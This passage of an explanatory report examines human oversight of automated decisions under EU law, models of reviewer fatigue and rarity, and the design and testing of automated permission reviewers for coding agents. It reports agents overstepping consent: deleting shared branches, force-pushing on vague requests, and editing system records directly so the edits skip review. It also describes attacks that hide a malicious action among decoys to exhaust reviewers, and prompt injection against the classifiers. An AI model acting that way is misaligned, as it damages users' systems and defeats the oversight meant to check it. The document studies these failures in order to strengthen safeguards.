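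The EDPS concludes that when reviewers rely heavily on a system's recommendations, an organisation should presume it is running an automated system and add safeguards. This resembles the SCHUFA ruling, but the EDPS states that its paper offers no legal interpretation, so a company cannot rely on it to establish what Article 22 requires.

Both regulators look at how often reviewers disagree with the system, although neither specifies what the rate should be. The EDPS cites an external audit of VioGén, Spain's tool for assessing the risk of domestic violence, which found that police officers followed the tool in 95 percent of cases. The EDPS treats this figure as a reason to ask whether the officers were exercising their own judgement. An override log has the same limit, since few overrides may mean either that the system is good or that nobody is checking.

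Planted errors are a better test. The ICO suggests "mystery shopping", in which an organisation feeds reviewers misleading information to see whether they disagree with the AI. The EDPS describes a version from airport security, where software inserts images of fictional weapons into the X-ray stream at unpredictable moments and immediately tells screeners whether they caught them. A company could similarly plant a few harmful commands among permission prompts, as long as the commands couldn't run. The EDPS also suggests asking reviewers for their own judgement before showing them the system's.

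### Complaints that software may not decide alone

The Digital Services Act lets online platforms use automated systems to remove users' content, restrict its visibility or suspend their accounts. Under Article 20, users then have at least six months to complain free of charge. The platform must decide these complaints under the supervision of appropriately qualified staff, and not solely by automated means. Small companies are generally exempt.

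People who report content can also complain when the platform decides to leave it up. The rule is unusual because it lets the target of a harassing post challenge a wrong "allow", provided they have seen the post and reported it. It is unsettled whether "supervision" requires a qualified person to read each complaint or to oversee software that drafts most of the answers.

### Whether any of this reaches AI products' safety checks

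| Automated decision | AI Act, Article 14 | GDPR, Article 22 | Digital Services Act complaint rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| A classifier blocks a coding agent's command | Probably not | Probably not | No |
| A filter withholds a chatbot's reply | Probably not | Probably not | Not in a private chat |
| A chatbot company closes an account | Probably not | Possibly | Probably not |
| A social network closes an account | Probably not | Possibly | Yes, unless the company is exempt |
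| Software rejects a job applicant | Yes, from December 2027 | Yes, if no person has a real influence | No |

Annex III of the AI Act does not list blocking a coding agent's commands as a high-risk use. The Act also covers "safety components", which the July 2026 definition says include components meant to prevent risks to the health and safety of persons or property. But a safety component makes a system high-risk only in certain regulated products or in critical infrastructure such as the water supply. Elsewhere, a check that stops an agent from destroying files would not be high-risk on this ground, even if it meets the definition. McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* reports that, even in critical infrastructure, the Commission's draft guidelines exclude AI used solely for cybersecurity. At a water company, a check that only blocks malicious code would therefore not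 be high-risk, while one that keeps an agent from opening the wrong valve might be.

A general-purpose product could also be high-risk because of how its provider presents it. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a system is high-risk if its provider presents it as useful for nearly everything without consistently excluding high-risk uses. Excluding those uses in the terms of service is not enough if the advertising shows the assistant sorting job applications. This rule is unlikely to cover a tool sold only for programming, but it could cover a general office agent. The guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

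The law firm Addleshaw Goddard notes, citing the same draft, that adding a human reviewer does not take a system out of the high-risk category. Under the GDPR, by contrast, real human involvement takes a decision outside Article 22. A company whose reviewers are genuinely involved in screening job applicants could therefore fall outside Article 22 and still have to meet every requirement in Article 14 of the AI Act.

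Whether Article 22 applies depends on how a decision affects a person. A programmer whose command is blocked has usually lost a few minutes, but someone who loses an account may lose their income, and courts have taken that seriously. In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled on the cases of drivers whose accounts Uber had deactivated over suspected fraud, and found that human involvement in the process was little more than symbolic. Whether losing a chatbot account is as significant probably depends on what the person used it for. A chatbot company probably does not owe its users the complaint procedure, because that duty applies to services that spread users' content to the public.

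One new rule applies directly to safety filters. Since 2 December 2026, the AI Act has banned AI systems that generate realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. The ban also covers a system built for other purposes if it can foreseeably and repeatedly produce such images and its provider lacks adequate safeguards. The European Union gives runtime guardrails, content classifiers and filters as examples of safeguards. The provider must make the safeguards work and correct any misuse it observes or hears about, but the rule does not require a person to approve what the safeguards let through.

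### Green's case against relying on oversight

*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2022) examines 41 laws, bills and policy documents from around the world, including the GDPR and the first draft of the AI Act. Some restrict decisions made solely by software, some require that officials keep the discretion to overrule it, and others call for "meaningful" human involvement. Green argues that all of them assume people can oversee algorithms effectively, while most of the research suggests they cannot do so reliably.

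If that is right, the rules are harmful as well as ineffective. Because a caseworker signs off each result, a welfare agency may adopt an error-prone algorithm that the public would otherwise have rejected. When the algorithm fails, the agency and the company that sold it can blame the caseworker. Green does not conclude that governments should let algorithms decide alone, or that they should never use them.

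Under the proposal, an agency that wants to use an algorithm would first have to explain in writing why an algorithm suits the decision, and provide evidence that the planned human oversight works and that the algorithm improves human decisions. The agency could not use an algorithm that violates fundamental rights or is untrustworthy, even with a human reviewer. It would have to publish its justification, and could use the algorithm only after democratic review and approval.

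Later work accepts much of this criticism but tries harder to repair oversight. The EDPS agrees that adding a person does not by itself improve outcomes, and proposes better conditions for reviewers. It also describes "institutionalised distrust", a proposal by Johann Laux, who co-wrote the automation bias paper. Organisations would justify their systems in writing and publish tests of how well oversight performs, much as Green wants. Laux also wants the design to anticipate overseers' mistakes and self-interest. Overseers would serve limited terms, decide in groups and have narrow mandates, and people affected could challenge the results in court.

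Another answer is that the AI Act already requires oversight to be effective, as Laux and Ruschemeier argue, so such a law need not legitimise useless review. But they also explain how hard automation bias is to prove, which weakens that answer. If the regulator or the injured person must show afterwards that a reviewer approved decisions without checking them, most failures will go unpunished. Green's proposal puts the burden of proof on the agency, which can test its reviewers before anyone is harmed. The closest provision in the AI Act is Article 27, which requires public bodies and some private ones to assess a high-risk system's effect on fundamental rights before first using it. The assessment must describe the human oversight, but it need not include evidence that the oversight works, and the public has no vote on it.

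Green's proposal is also harder to apply to a private company than to a welfare agency. A firm that updates its command classifier every week cannot wait for public approval each time, and it is unclear which public would give it. The demand for evidence is easier to apply, since a company that presents permission prompts as a safeguard could publish how many harmful commands its users stop.

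## Models of how much a human reviewer can add

Researchers also use models to calculate how much harm would get through if a check and a reviewer behaved in certain ways. Because a reviewer has limited time, these models treat review as a choice of which cases to escalate. Researchers can't learn from these models how good real reviewers are, but they can learn which facts about reviewers matter most.

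### The harm that gets through

Harm can get past a check and a reviewer in two ways:

harm let through = harmful cases the check allows + harmful cases the check escalates and the person wrongly approves

Suppose there are H harmful cases, the check fails to escalate a share m of them, and the reviewer catches a share c of those it escalates. The number of harmful cases prevented is H × (1 − m) × c, and the number let through is H × [m + (1 − m) × (1 − c)]. Even a perfect reviewer can't stop cases the check never escalates, and an excellent check achieves little if the reviewer catches almost none of the harmful cases they see.

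Suppose a coding agent takes 10,000 actions, 10 of them harmful, and a filter with a false alarm rate of 8.5 percent and a miss rate of 6.6 percent decides which ones to send to a human reviewer. The number of harmful actions is invented, but the error rates come from Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, where a second AI stage, rather than a person, judges what the filter flags. The filter flags about 849 harmless actions and 9.3 harmful ones, so roughly 1 in 92 of the actions the reviewer sees is harmful. That is about 11 times the rate in the agent's work overall, but the reviewer will still approve dozens of harmless actions between one harmful action and the next.

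| Arrangement | Harmful actions let through, out of 10 | Harmless actions stopped, out of 9,990 |
|---|---|---|
| No check and no reviewer | 10 | 0 |
| The filter blocks whatever it flags | 0.7 | 849 |
| The filter escalates to a perfect reviewer | 0.7 | 0 |
| The filter escalates to a reviewer who catches one in seven | 8.7 | Depends on how many they refuse |

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment in which paid testers caught a planted dangerous command about one time in seven. With a reviewer who catches that share, a filter that missed nothing would prevent fewer than 0.1 additional harmful actions. Raising the reviewer's catch rate to one in two would prevent about 3.3 additional harmful actions.

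The weak reviewer prevents only 1.3 of the 10 harmful actions, compared with no safeguard. Compared with a filter that blocks whatever it flags, the same reviewer allows 8 more harmful actions and up to 849 more harmless ones, or up to about 106 harmless actions for each harmful one. This trade-off is not worthwhile if a blocked action only has to be retried.

### Deciding which cases to escalate

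Work on classifiers that may abstain goes back to a 1957 paper by Chow. In the standard version, the classifier receives a fixed penalty for each abstention. If the penalty is 1 for an error and 0.1 for abstaining, it should abstain whenever its probability of being right is below 90 percent. A check that escalates every case with a middling score works this way.

Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017) pointed out in *Predict Responsibly* that a fixed penalty for passing a case to a person makes sense only if the person is equally reliable on every case. They proposed learning to defer, in which the model also learns where the person tends to go wrong. Their example is a model for detecting skin cancer that does badly on melanomas without pigment. If the doctor is even worse at spotting these, the model should decide them itself, despite its uncertainty. If the doctor is biased against some group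 of patients, the model should send the doctor fewer of that group's cases.

When all errors are equally bad, the best rule is to send a case to a human reviewer if the reviewer is at least as likely as the software to be right about it. If the software has a 70 percent chance of being right and the reviewer is right about such cases only 60 percent of the time, the software should decide.

Errors in safety decisions seldom do equal harm. *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (Alves, Leitão and colleagues, 2024) lets the cost of errors vary and limits how many cases each reviewer can take. Without such limits, the best rule would send every case to whichever expert outperformed the others. The system estimates each expert's chance of error on each case, then looks for the assignment with the lowest cost within the limits. With nine simulated fraud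 analysts, it reduced the cost of errors by 8.4 percent on average.

Human review can be worse than an automatic block when wrongly allowing a command does much more harm than wrongly blocking one. Suppose a command has a 10 percent chance of being harmful, and the loss is 50 for a wrong "allow" and 1 for a wrong block. Blocking the command gives an average loss of 0.9, and allowing it gives 5. A reviewer who approves every harmless command does better than blocking only if they also catch more than 82 percent of the harmful ones, even ignoring the time the review takes. With a reviewer who catches one in seven, the average loss is about 4.3, so the company would do much better to block the command.

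### A reviewer who tires

These methods assume that a person's reliability stays the same however many cases they have seen. Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026) dropped this assumption in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*. One of their simulated experts starts at 80 percent accuracy, warms up to 95 percent and then declines towards 50 percent. The expert tires only from cases the software passes on, so each escalation can make later ones less useful.

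In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026), an independent researcher, applied this idea to coding agents. Turan credits Zhang and colleagues with the idea of a reviewer who tires, and Alves and colleagues with the treatment of costs and capacity. Turan collected 125 agent actions, many chosen to be difficult, such as a deletion command hidden in encoded text, and labelled 42 as safe, 52 as needing approval and 31 as ones to block. Fixed rules scored the risk of clear cases from 0 to 100, and an AI model scored the rest. Actions that score below a threshold run automatically, and the others go to the reviewer.

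Turan then set penalties of 1 for escalating a safe action, 5 for automatically allowing one that needed approval and 50 for automatically allowing one that should have been blocked. With these penalties and a perfect reviewer, the policy with the lowest total penalty is to escalate almost everything, because the scores don't separate safe actions from dangerous ones well enough.

Next Turan replaced the perfect reviewer with one who tires after a set number of cases, the reviewer's capacity. With a capacity of 25, the reviewer catches every dangerous action among the first 25 cases. The catch rate then falls by two percentage points with each further case until the 65th, and stays at 20 percent from there. Turan tried different thresholds and added up the dangerous actions that the check allowed and those that the reviewer approved.

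| Reviewer's capacity | Best escalation rate | Danger let through at the best rate | Danger let through at full escalation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 cases | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 cases | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 cases | 72% | 22% | 39% |

At full escalation with a capacity of 25, the reviewer handles the last 60 of the 125 cases at the lowest catch rate. Escalating fewer cases lets some dangerous actions run without review but keeps the reviewer more alert for the rest. The percentages appear to weight all dangerous actions equally, from commands that merely needed approval to catastrophes, without using the costs of 5 and 50.

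Turan assumes that reviewers tire and did not observe any reviewers at work. Turan writes that the result, that escalating more cases can let more harm through, follows directly from this assumption. It could not happen if reviewers never tired or lost concentration. Turan also assumes that a fresh reviewer makes no mistakes, whereas the testers in Anthropic's experiment caught only about 17 percent of dangerous commands even early in a session.

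The evidence that reviewers disagree is also weaker than it first appears, because the three reviewers were AI personas, one cautious, one pragmatic and one strict about compliance. They labelled the 125 actions and agreed only moderately, with a kappa of 0.52 (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The pragmatic persona called 87 actions safe and the cautious one 45, which may reflect their instructions more than how much people would disagree. Turan calls for a study of people to measure how reliability falls with workload and to repeat the test of agreement.

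Dangerous actions also make up two-thirds of Turan's set, far more than in ordinary use. If a reviewer with a capacity of 25 took all 858 cases from the earlier example in one sitting, they would catch about 24 percent of the harmful ones, and 7.7 of the 10 harmful actions would get through. If they took all 10,000 actions, 8 would get through. If a much stricter filter escalated only 25 cases, including half of the harmful ones, 5 would get through. On Turan's assumptions, the case for escalating selectively is therefore even stronger when harm is rare.

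The argument doesn't depend on the exact shape of Turan's curve. Escalating more cases lets more harm through whenever the reviewer's catch rate falls by a larger proportion than the number of harmful cases they see rises. Moving from 858 cases to all 10,000 gives the reviewer nearly 12 times the work but only 7 percent more harmful actions to catch. A reviewer who caught half of the harmful cases in the smaller queue would have to catch at least 47 percent in the larger one to stop as many.

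An attacker could exploit such a reviewer by hiding one malicious action among harmless ones. In Turan's simulation, a guard that escalates 88 percent of routine actions gives the attacker a 40 percent chance of approval after 50 decoys. A guard that escalates 26 percent resists the attack until about 100 decoys, but an attacker who keeps adding them eventually succeeds as often as against the first guard.

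Real people's performance does change during a session, though not always in the way Turan assumes. In *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026) cite a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms. The radiologists correctly cleared 83 percent of healthy cases in the early morning and 72 percent in the late morning. This decline consisted of extra false alarms, whereas Turan's tired reviewer approves too much. Mou and colleagues also found nine people in an image-labelling dataset whose accuracy fell by more than 10 percentage points between the first and second halves of their sessions.

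Mou and colleagues' software tracks how often the expert has recently been right, instead of assuming a curve. It can do this only for cases it has passed to the expert, and only if somebody later checks the expert's answers. That second condition is hard to meet for permission prompts, since a wrongly approved command may go unnoticed for months. Mou and colleagues, like Zhang and colleagues, tested their system on simulated experts.

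### Why people miss rare targets

Even a fresh reviewer may miss a larger share of harmful cases when they are rare. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect and study it by having people search for targets, such as weapons in X-rays of bags. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that untrained people can miss 40 percent or more of targets when a tenth of images or fewer contain one. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* notes that the effect persists in trained searchers such as radiologists and airport screeners.

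People might miss rare targets because they become worse at telling targets from other things, or because they demand more evidence before saying "yes". *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications and found strong support for the second explanation. When targets were rare, people became much more reluctant to report one, but their ability to tell targets from other things didn't change significantly. Smaller studies reported larger shifts, so publication bias may have inflated the average shift.

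This reluctance is partly reasonable. Suppose a warning sign is 10 times as common in harmful commands as in harmless ones. If half of all commands are harmful, a command with the sign has a 91 percent chance of being harmful. If 1 in 92 is harmful, the chance is only about 10 percent. In the second case, a reviewer who approves commands with the sign will usually be right, but may still be making a serious mistake if wrongly allowing a command does 50 times as much harm as wrongly blocking one.

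Immediate feedback after each case made people even more reluctant to report a target, perhaps because it kept confirming that most cases were harmless. A programmer may get similar feedback when the commands they approve keep working. In some sorting tasks without feedback, however, people start to put borderline cases in the rare category. Moderators who never learn how their decisions turned out might therefore become too strict.

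People may also miss rare targets because they get bored and their minds wander. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, analysed 60 people who searched for a T among Ls, with a target in either 10 or 50 percent of trials. After a quarter of the trials, the researchers asked participants whether they had been thinking about something else. Mind wandering accounted for most of the low-prevalence effect in most of the analyses, although Dewis and colleagues think that rarity probably has some direct effect too. If they are right, shorter sessions might help more than reminders that harm is possible.

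Reviewers may also have little incentive to concentrate. Suppose an employer pays a bonus for accurate final decisions. If the AI is wrong in 1 case in 10, a careful reviewer can improve accuracy by up to 10 percentage points, but if it is wrong in 1 case in 1,000, by at most a tenth of a point. The bonus would then have to be 100 times as large to reward the same care. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026) proves that, when pay depends only on accuracy, the cost of keeping people attentive grows without limit as the AI improves.

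It is uncertain how far the laboratory results apply to permission prompts. Reading a shell command is a different task from finding a shape on a screen. Most of the low-prevalence experiments that Caruso and colleagues pooled put targets in 2 to 5 percent of trials, and few went below 1 percent. The filtered queue, with 1 harmful action in 92 (about 1.1 percent), is near the bottom of the range tested, and an unfiltered stream with 1 in 1,000 (0.1 percent) is well below it.

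### How routing decides what reviewers see

Even an attentive reviewer can do little if the automated check sends them the wrong cases. In *Beyond accuracy*, Yorke (2026) had GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, sort 1,200 questions put to UK prime ministers into 21 policy topics. The study tested eight setups, which differed in things such as whether the model wrote out its reasoning first. All eight matched human coders' labels 68 to 70 percent of the time.

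Yorke then applied the same hypothetical rule to each setup, flagging any answer with a confidence score below 0.99 for human review. The rule flagged 0.9 to 41.0 percent of the answers, depending on the setup. In the default setup it flagged 36 percent, and the remaining answers were 84 percent accurate, compared with 70 percent overall. When the model reasoned first, the rule flagged 0.9 percent, or about 11 answers. This setup made nearly 380 errors, so even a perfect reviewer could have corrected only about 3 percent of them.

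Yorke may have taken some scores from a point in the text before the model had settled on its answer, which could explain part of the difference. Yorke did not observe any reviewers' decisions, and sorting questions by topic is not a safety check. But a company could easily make the same mistake, for instance by keeping its old threshold after changing its safety model's prompt. The wording of a policy such as "a person reviews uncertain cases" would be the same before and after the change.

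Escalating only the cases on which several versions of a model disagree would leave a similar gap. For 191 questions, all eight setups gave the same label and the human coders gave a different one. The coders may have been wrong about some of these, but no reviewer would have seen any of them.

A company can use human judgements, instead of trusting the scores, to decide which outputs people review. In the method from *Principled Human–AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows* (Cho and Sun, 2026), experts first judge a selection of the AI's outputs. The company then uses their verdicts to choose a threshold that keeps the error rate among unreviewed outputs below a limit, with a statistical guarantee. Simpler rules that released answers after consistently high scores either exceeded a 5 percent error limit or automated at most 1.3 percent of tasks. A 5 percent limit would be useless for rare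 harm, because an agent with 10 harmful actions in 10,000 meets it without any review.

### Measurements that would test the models

The most direct test of Turan's model would randomly assign reviewers to different escalation rates and count all the harm that gets through, including harm the automated check allows. The model predicts that the least harm gets through at a middle rate. If the least harm got through at full escalation, even in long sessions, the model would be wrong for that kind of work.

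A cheaper test would spread planted harmful commands, a version of the ICO's "mystery shopping", across a session. If reviewers caught as large a share around the 200th prompt as around the 10th, fatigue would not be a reason to escalate less. Planting is hard to avoid because, in the earlier example, only about 9 of every 10,000 actions are harmful and reach the reviewer, too few to distinguish a catch rate of 14 percent from one of 30 percent. But planting 10 more would raise the harmful share of the queue from 1 in 92 to about 1 in 45, and reviewers may catch more when harm is less rare. Researchers could vary the number of prompts and the share of harmful ones separately to help distinguish fatigue from the effect of rarity.

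Such studies should also count the harmless commands that reviewers refuse, since a remedy may work only by making reviewers stricter. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, one method that did reduce the low-prevalence effect, bursts of frequent targets with feedback, also raised false alarms.

*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends recording how long approvals take and how often reviewers edit or reject a proposal, checking the quality of a sample of their reviews, and planting errors for them to catch. Approval times are as ambiguous as override rates, since a fast approval may come from an expert who recognises a safe command.

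The hardest thing to measure is how much harm the filter allows without escalating. In the earlier example, it lets through 0.7 harmful actions among about 9,140, or about 1 in 14,000. To be 95 percent confident that the rate was no higher than that, experts would have to inspect about 42,000 randomly chosen allowed actions and find nothing harmful. Developers therefore test their filters on collections of known harmful actions, and the 6.6 percent miss rate in the example comes from only 52 such actions. How well that rate predicts misses in ordinary use depends on whether the collection resembles the harmful actions that nobody has noticed yet.

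## Automated reviewers that replace human approval, and tests of them

The filter in the earlier calculations is the first of two AI stages in Claude Code's auto mode. Together they form an automated reviewer that answers "Yes" or "No" in place of the programmer. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* introduced it in March 2026 as a research preview for customers on the Team plan. OpenAI released a similar reviewer, Auto-review, for its coding agent Codex in April.

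### How auto mode decides

Anthropic sorts the agent's actions into three tiers. The first tier runs without review and consists of tools that can't change anything, such as reading and searching files, plus whatever the user's standing rules allow. In auto mode, Claude Code ignores any standing rule broad enough to permit almost any program, such as one allowing every command that starts with `python`, because the commands that can do the most damage would otherwise skip review. Narrow rules, such as one for running a project's tests, still apply.

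The second tier, edits to files inside the project, also runs without review. Anthropic reasons that the programmer can inspect these edits afterwards with version control, and that checking each one would slow down routine coding. But in current versions, edits to a list of protected files, including Git's own records and Claude Code's settings, go to the reviewer.

The third tier covers all other actions, including shell commands, web requests, file operations outside the project and launching further agents to do part of the work. The classifier checks these actions in two stages. In the first, it is instructed to err towards blocking and gives a one-word verdict. Any action it passes runs immediately. If it flags the action, the model gets the same material again with a different final instruction, reasons through the case and gives the final verdict.

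In both stages the classifier sees only the user's messages and the agent's actions. Anthropic removes the results of the agent's tools, such as the contents of files, and also removes the agent's own explanations so that the agent can't persuade the classifier to approve an action. It tested two other arrangements on a set of real cases. Including the explanations and results made the classifier worse at catching overreach, meaning actions that go beyond what the user asked for. Showing it only the actions gave the fewest misses, but it then blocked things users had plainly requested, because the user's messages are its main evidence of consent.

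Judging whether the user consented is the harder half of the reviewer's job. Under its instructions, anything the agent chose on its own is unauthorised until the user says otherwise, and "can we fix this?" is a question, not an order. In one case from Anthropic's incident log, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (parallel versions of a project), and it began deleting them on the shared server. Auto mode should block this, since the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine.

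The command `rm -rf build` from the first example falls in the third tier. According to Anthropic's current documentation, Claude Code now uses Git to check for unsaved work in the project before such a deletion and passes the result to the classifier. This only partly makes up for the classifier not reading the folder's contents, because the check doesn't show whether anybody needs the unsaved work.

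Before the agent reads web pages, files and other tool results, a separate check scans them for prompt injection, which is text planted there to make the agent follow someone else's instructions. The check adds a warning when it finds something suspicious.

### What users can set, and what is always denied

Users and administrators configure Anthropic's classifier in ordinary sentences. By default, it treats only the project's folder and the online repositories already linked to the project as trusted. A company that wants its agents to write to its own cloud storage has to list that storage as trusted.

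The rules come in three lists. A "soft deny" rule blocks an action unless an exception in the "allow" list covers it or the user has asked for that exact action. "Force-push this branch", which overwrites the shared history of one version of the project, counts as an exact request, but "clean up the repo" doesn't. A "hard deny" rule blocks an action regardless of what the user says. By default, the only such rule is against sending code, secrets or other data to outsiders. A user who wants to do that must leave auto mode or run the command themselves.

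A hard-deny rule is a sentence that a model interprets, so it works only when the model recognises the action. The deny rules described earlier run before the classifier and need no interpretation, but they match only the wording of a command. A company that must prevent an action entirely has reason to use both.

Users can loosen the classifier by accident. If a user writes their own soft-deny list and forgets to include the marker that stands for the built-in rules, the new list replaces them. Someone who adds one prohibition can lose Anthropic's rules against force-pushing and releasing software to customers. As with Azure's confusing slider, a person trying to be stricter may end up with less protection and no immediate sign of it. Claude Code ignores soft-deny lists in a project's own files, so a downloaded project can't bring its own exceptions.

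### When the permission prompts return

The prompts return after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, and users can't change these limits. At the 0.4 percent false alarm rate Anthropic reports, an agent would take about 5,000 harmless actions before false alarms alone caused twenty blocks. Three in a row would be extremely unlikely if false alarms were independent, but they may not be, because an agent often tries the same thing several ways. Anthropic says that repeated blocks usually mean the classifier lacks information about the company's systems.

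The fallback counts blocked actions, so it brings a person back when the reviewer is too strict or the agent keeps trying something forbidden. It never triggers when the reviewer repeatedly allows actions it should block.

When nobody was present to answer a prompt, Claude Code originally ended the run once it reached either limit. Now the agent skips the blocked action and continues. If the classifier gives no usable answer, Claude Code blocks the action.

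A few deletions, such as removing the user's whole home folder, bypass the classifier and go straight to a person. The terminal shows a prompt with a two-minute countdown and denies the command if nobody responds. Under the veto rule described earlier, by contrast, an action goes ahead if nobody responds.

### Codex's Auto-review

OpenAI's Codex agent works in a sandbox, a restricted area where it can act freely. By default, it can read files, edit those in a chosen folder and run commands there, without network access. It must request approval to go further. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review* documentation, the feature changes only who answers the request, replacing the user with a second Codex agent whose only job is to judge it.

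Under this default, `rm -rf build` would normally run inside the project folder without review, even if the folder held the only copy of someone's work. OpenAI's reviewer checks actions that cross the boundary, while Anthropic's also checks many commands that stay inside the project. However, the operating system enforces Codex's boundary even if the reviewer would have missed the danger.

The two reviewers also get different evidence. OpenAI's reads a shortened transcript that normally includes the agent's visible updates and tool results, and it can open files, though it rarely does. It can therefore sometimes check what a script contains before approving it, but hostile text in a file can also reach it. Anthropic avoids that risk by removing tool results. Neither reviewer receives the agent's private reasoning.

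After a denial, Codex tells the agent to find a materially safer method or to stop and ask. Three denials in a row, or ten among the last fifty reviews in the same turn, end the turn. The user can pick a denied action and approve it for one retry. The reviewer then checks the retry, counting the user's approval as strong evidence, but it can refuse again if the policy doesn't let users overrule that kind of denial. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, found that Codex also withholds approval when its reviewer takes too long or returns a garbled answer.

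*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports a snapshot of 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and ran without review. An automated reviewer checked the other 720, approving 713 and denying 7. After four of the denials, the agent found a safer way to proceed, and after the other three, it stopped to ask the user.

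Under manual approval, the same work would have interrupted people 720 times instead of three. The snapshot is meant as an illustration, and the ratios depend on the sandbox and the work. It measures interruptions, not harm, so the figures would be the same if one of the 713 approved actions, or one of the 9,280 that no reviewer saw, had been a mistake.

### The companies' own tests

Anthropic tested its classifier on three sets of actions and reported each stage separately.

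| Test set | Cases | Error | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary actions from staff sessions | 10,000 | False alarms | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Real cases of overreach | 52 | Misses | 6.6% | 17% |
| Synthetic attempts to send data out | 1,000 | Misses | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes most of the false alarms, but it also releases some actions that the first stage had rightly stopped. In the earlier stream of 10,000 actions with 10 harmful ones, it would allow about 809 harmless actions that the first stage had stopped, along with one more harmful action. A false alarm usually just makes the agent retry once, so whether the second stage is an improvement depends on how bad that one harmful action is.

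In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the action as dangerous but wrongly concluded that the user had consented to it. For example, it identified a force-push as dangerous but treated "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) as permission for it. Anthropic tried rewording the instructions, but every fix it found did more harm than good.

The 17 percent miss rate comes from about 9 misses in 52 cases, so the true rate for such actions could plausibly be from 9 to 30 percent. Anthropic took the cases from sessions in which an employee refused the action or a later check flagged it, so the set leaves out overreach that nobody noticed. Since people had already caught some of these actions, the set isn't a fair test of whether the classifier catches more than people do.

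On OpenAI's side, the reviewer approved 99.1 percent of a sample of requests that users had approved in March 2026. That measures how rarely it gets in the way, on the assumption that the users were right. Because dangerous actions are rare in OpenAI's own traffic, Trębacz and colleagues measured safety on synthetic cases:

- The reviewer denied 90.3 percent of cases of overreach.
- It denied 99.3 percent of prompt injections that aimed to run hostile code, steal secrets or upload data.
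- It rejected at least one action in 96.1 percent of the runs in a hard set from MonitoringBench, a collection of test runs.

OpenAI's post doesn't give the number of cases in any of these sets, so we can't tell how precise the percentages are. The 99.3 percent leaves out attacks that delete or tamper with data. Including them lowers the rate to 90.2 percent, although Trębacz and colleagues say the reviewer mostly allowed the additional cases because they weren't serious, and that researchers often agreed. The MonitoringBench measure is also generous, because it counts a run as caught if the reviewer rejects any action, even if a different action does the damage.

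OpenAI's reviewer caught 90.3 percent of overreach cases and so missed 9.7 percent, compared with 17 percent for Anthropic's. These rates don't show which reviewer is better, because one company wrote its test cases and the other collected them from real sessions, and either set may be harder.

### How 17 percent and 81 percent can both be right

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, April 2026) reports the first independent test of auto mode. Its benchmark, AmPermBench, has 128 tasks in managing software systems. In each task, the user's goal is clear, but the request leaves open which items it covers, how far the effects may reach or how risky the action is. The agent took 253 actions that changed something, and auto mode missed 81.0 percent of the harmful ones (95 percent confidence interval 73.8 to 87.4).

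Part of the gap arises because auto mode allows edits to project files without review, so the classifier never saw 93 of the 253 actions (36.8 percent). Among the other 160, it missed 70.3 percent of the harmful actions. If harmful actions were split between the two groups in the same proportion as all actions, the unseen edits would account for about 37 points of the overall miss rate and the classifier's own misses for about 44, for a total of 81.

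The rest of the gap comes from the tasks. A miss rate depends on the cases as well as the reviewer, and Ji and colleagues deliberately chose cases in which consent is doubtful. Anthropic had found that its classifier mostly goes wrong on consent, so a test made up of such cases should produce many more misses than a mix that includes obvious ones. Ji and colleagues say that the two figures come from different kinds of work and don't contradict each other.

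The false alarm rate on the same 160 actions may be more worrying than the misses. The classifier blocked 31.9 percent of the harmless actions and 29.7 percent of the harmful ones, so a block on these tasks was almost no indication of whether an action was harmful. Moving the threshold wouldn't help much, because a stricter setting would mostly block more of both kinds. Whether an action was harmful depended on what the user meant, and the classifier didn't have that information. A permission prompt at least goes to the user, who does have it.

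The file edits are a more practical problem. On clean-up tasks, where the miss rate reached 92.9 percent, agents often couldn't find the command-line tool they expected and edited the system's records directly instead. These edits bypassed review, though the agents weren't trying to avoid it. Anthropic argues that programmers can undo edits with version control. This holds for source code, but less well for a file that controls a running system, where an edit may take effect before anyone looks at it. The protected files now cover some such cases, but ordinary edits in the project still run unreviewed.

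### Outside tests published in August

In August 2026, Anthropic announced auto mode as the default on several plans. The announcement included two tests by outside companies and the experiment with paid testers mentioned earlier.

In the first test, Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, spent two weeks inserting synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. Apollo gave Anthropic a set of successful attacks, and Anthropic improved the classifier, mainly by giving it more information, such as whether a repository is public. Apollo then retested the classifier, including on attacks it had not shared. According to Anthropic, the improved classifier caught about half of the unshared attacks it had previously missed, and missed about 2 percent of those it had previously caught. Across the shared and unshared attacks together, the miss rate fell from 12 to 7 percent.

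The attacks Apollo kept back are the better evidence, because Anthropic couldn't have tuned the classifier to them. The fall from 12 to 7 percent was measured partly on attacks that Anthropic had seen. Anthropic says the attacks were more malicious than anything its agent would do unprompted, so 7 percent doesn't measure the miss rate in ordinary use.

Trajectory Labs, hired by Anthropic, tested only prompt injection. It ran 72 scenarios ten times each, and none of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode. But without a reviewer, only 0.09 percent of attempts on the same models succeeded on average, or about 1 in 1,100, so the reviewer had almost nothing to catch.

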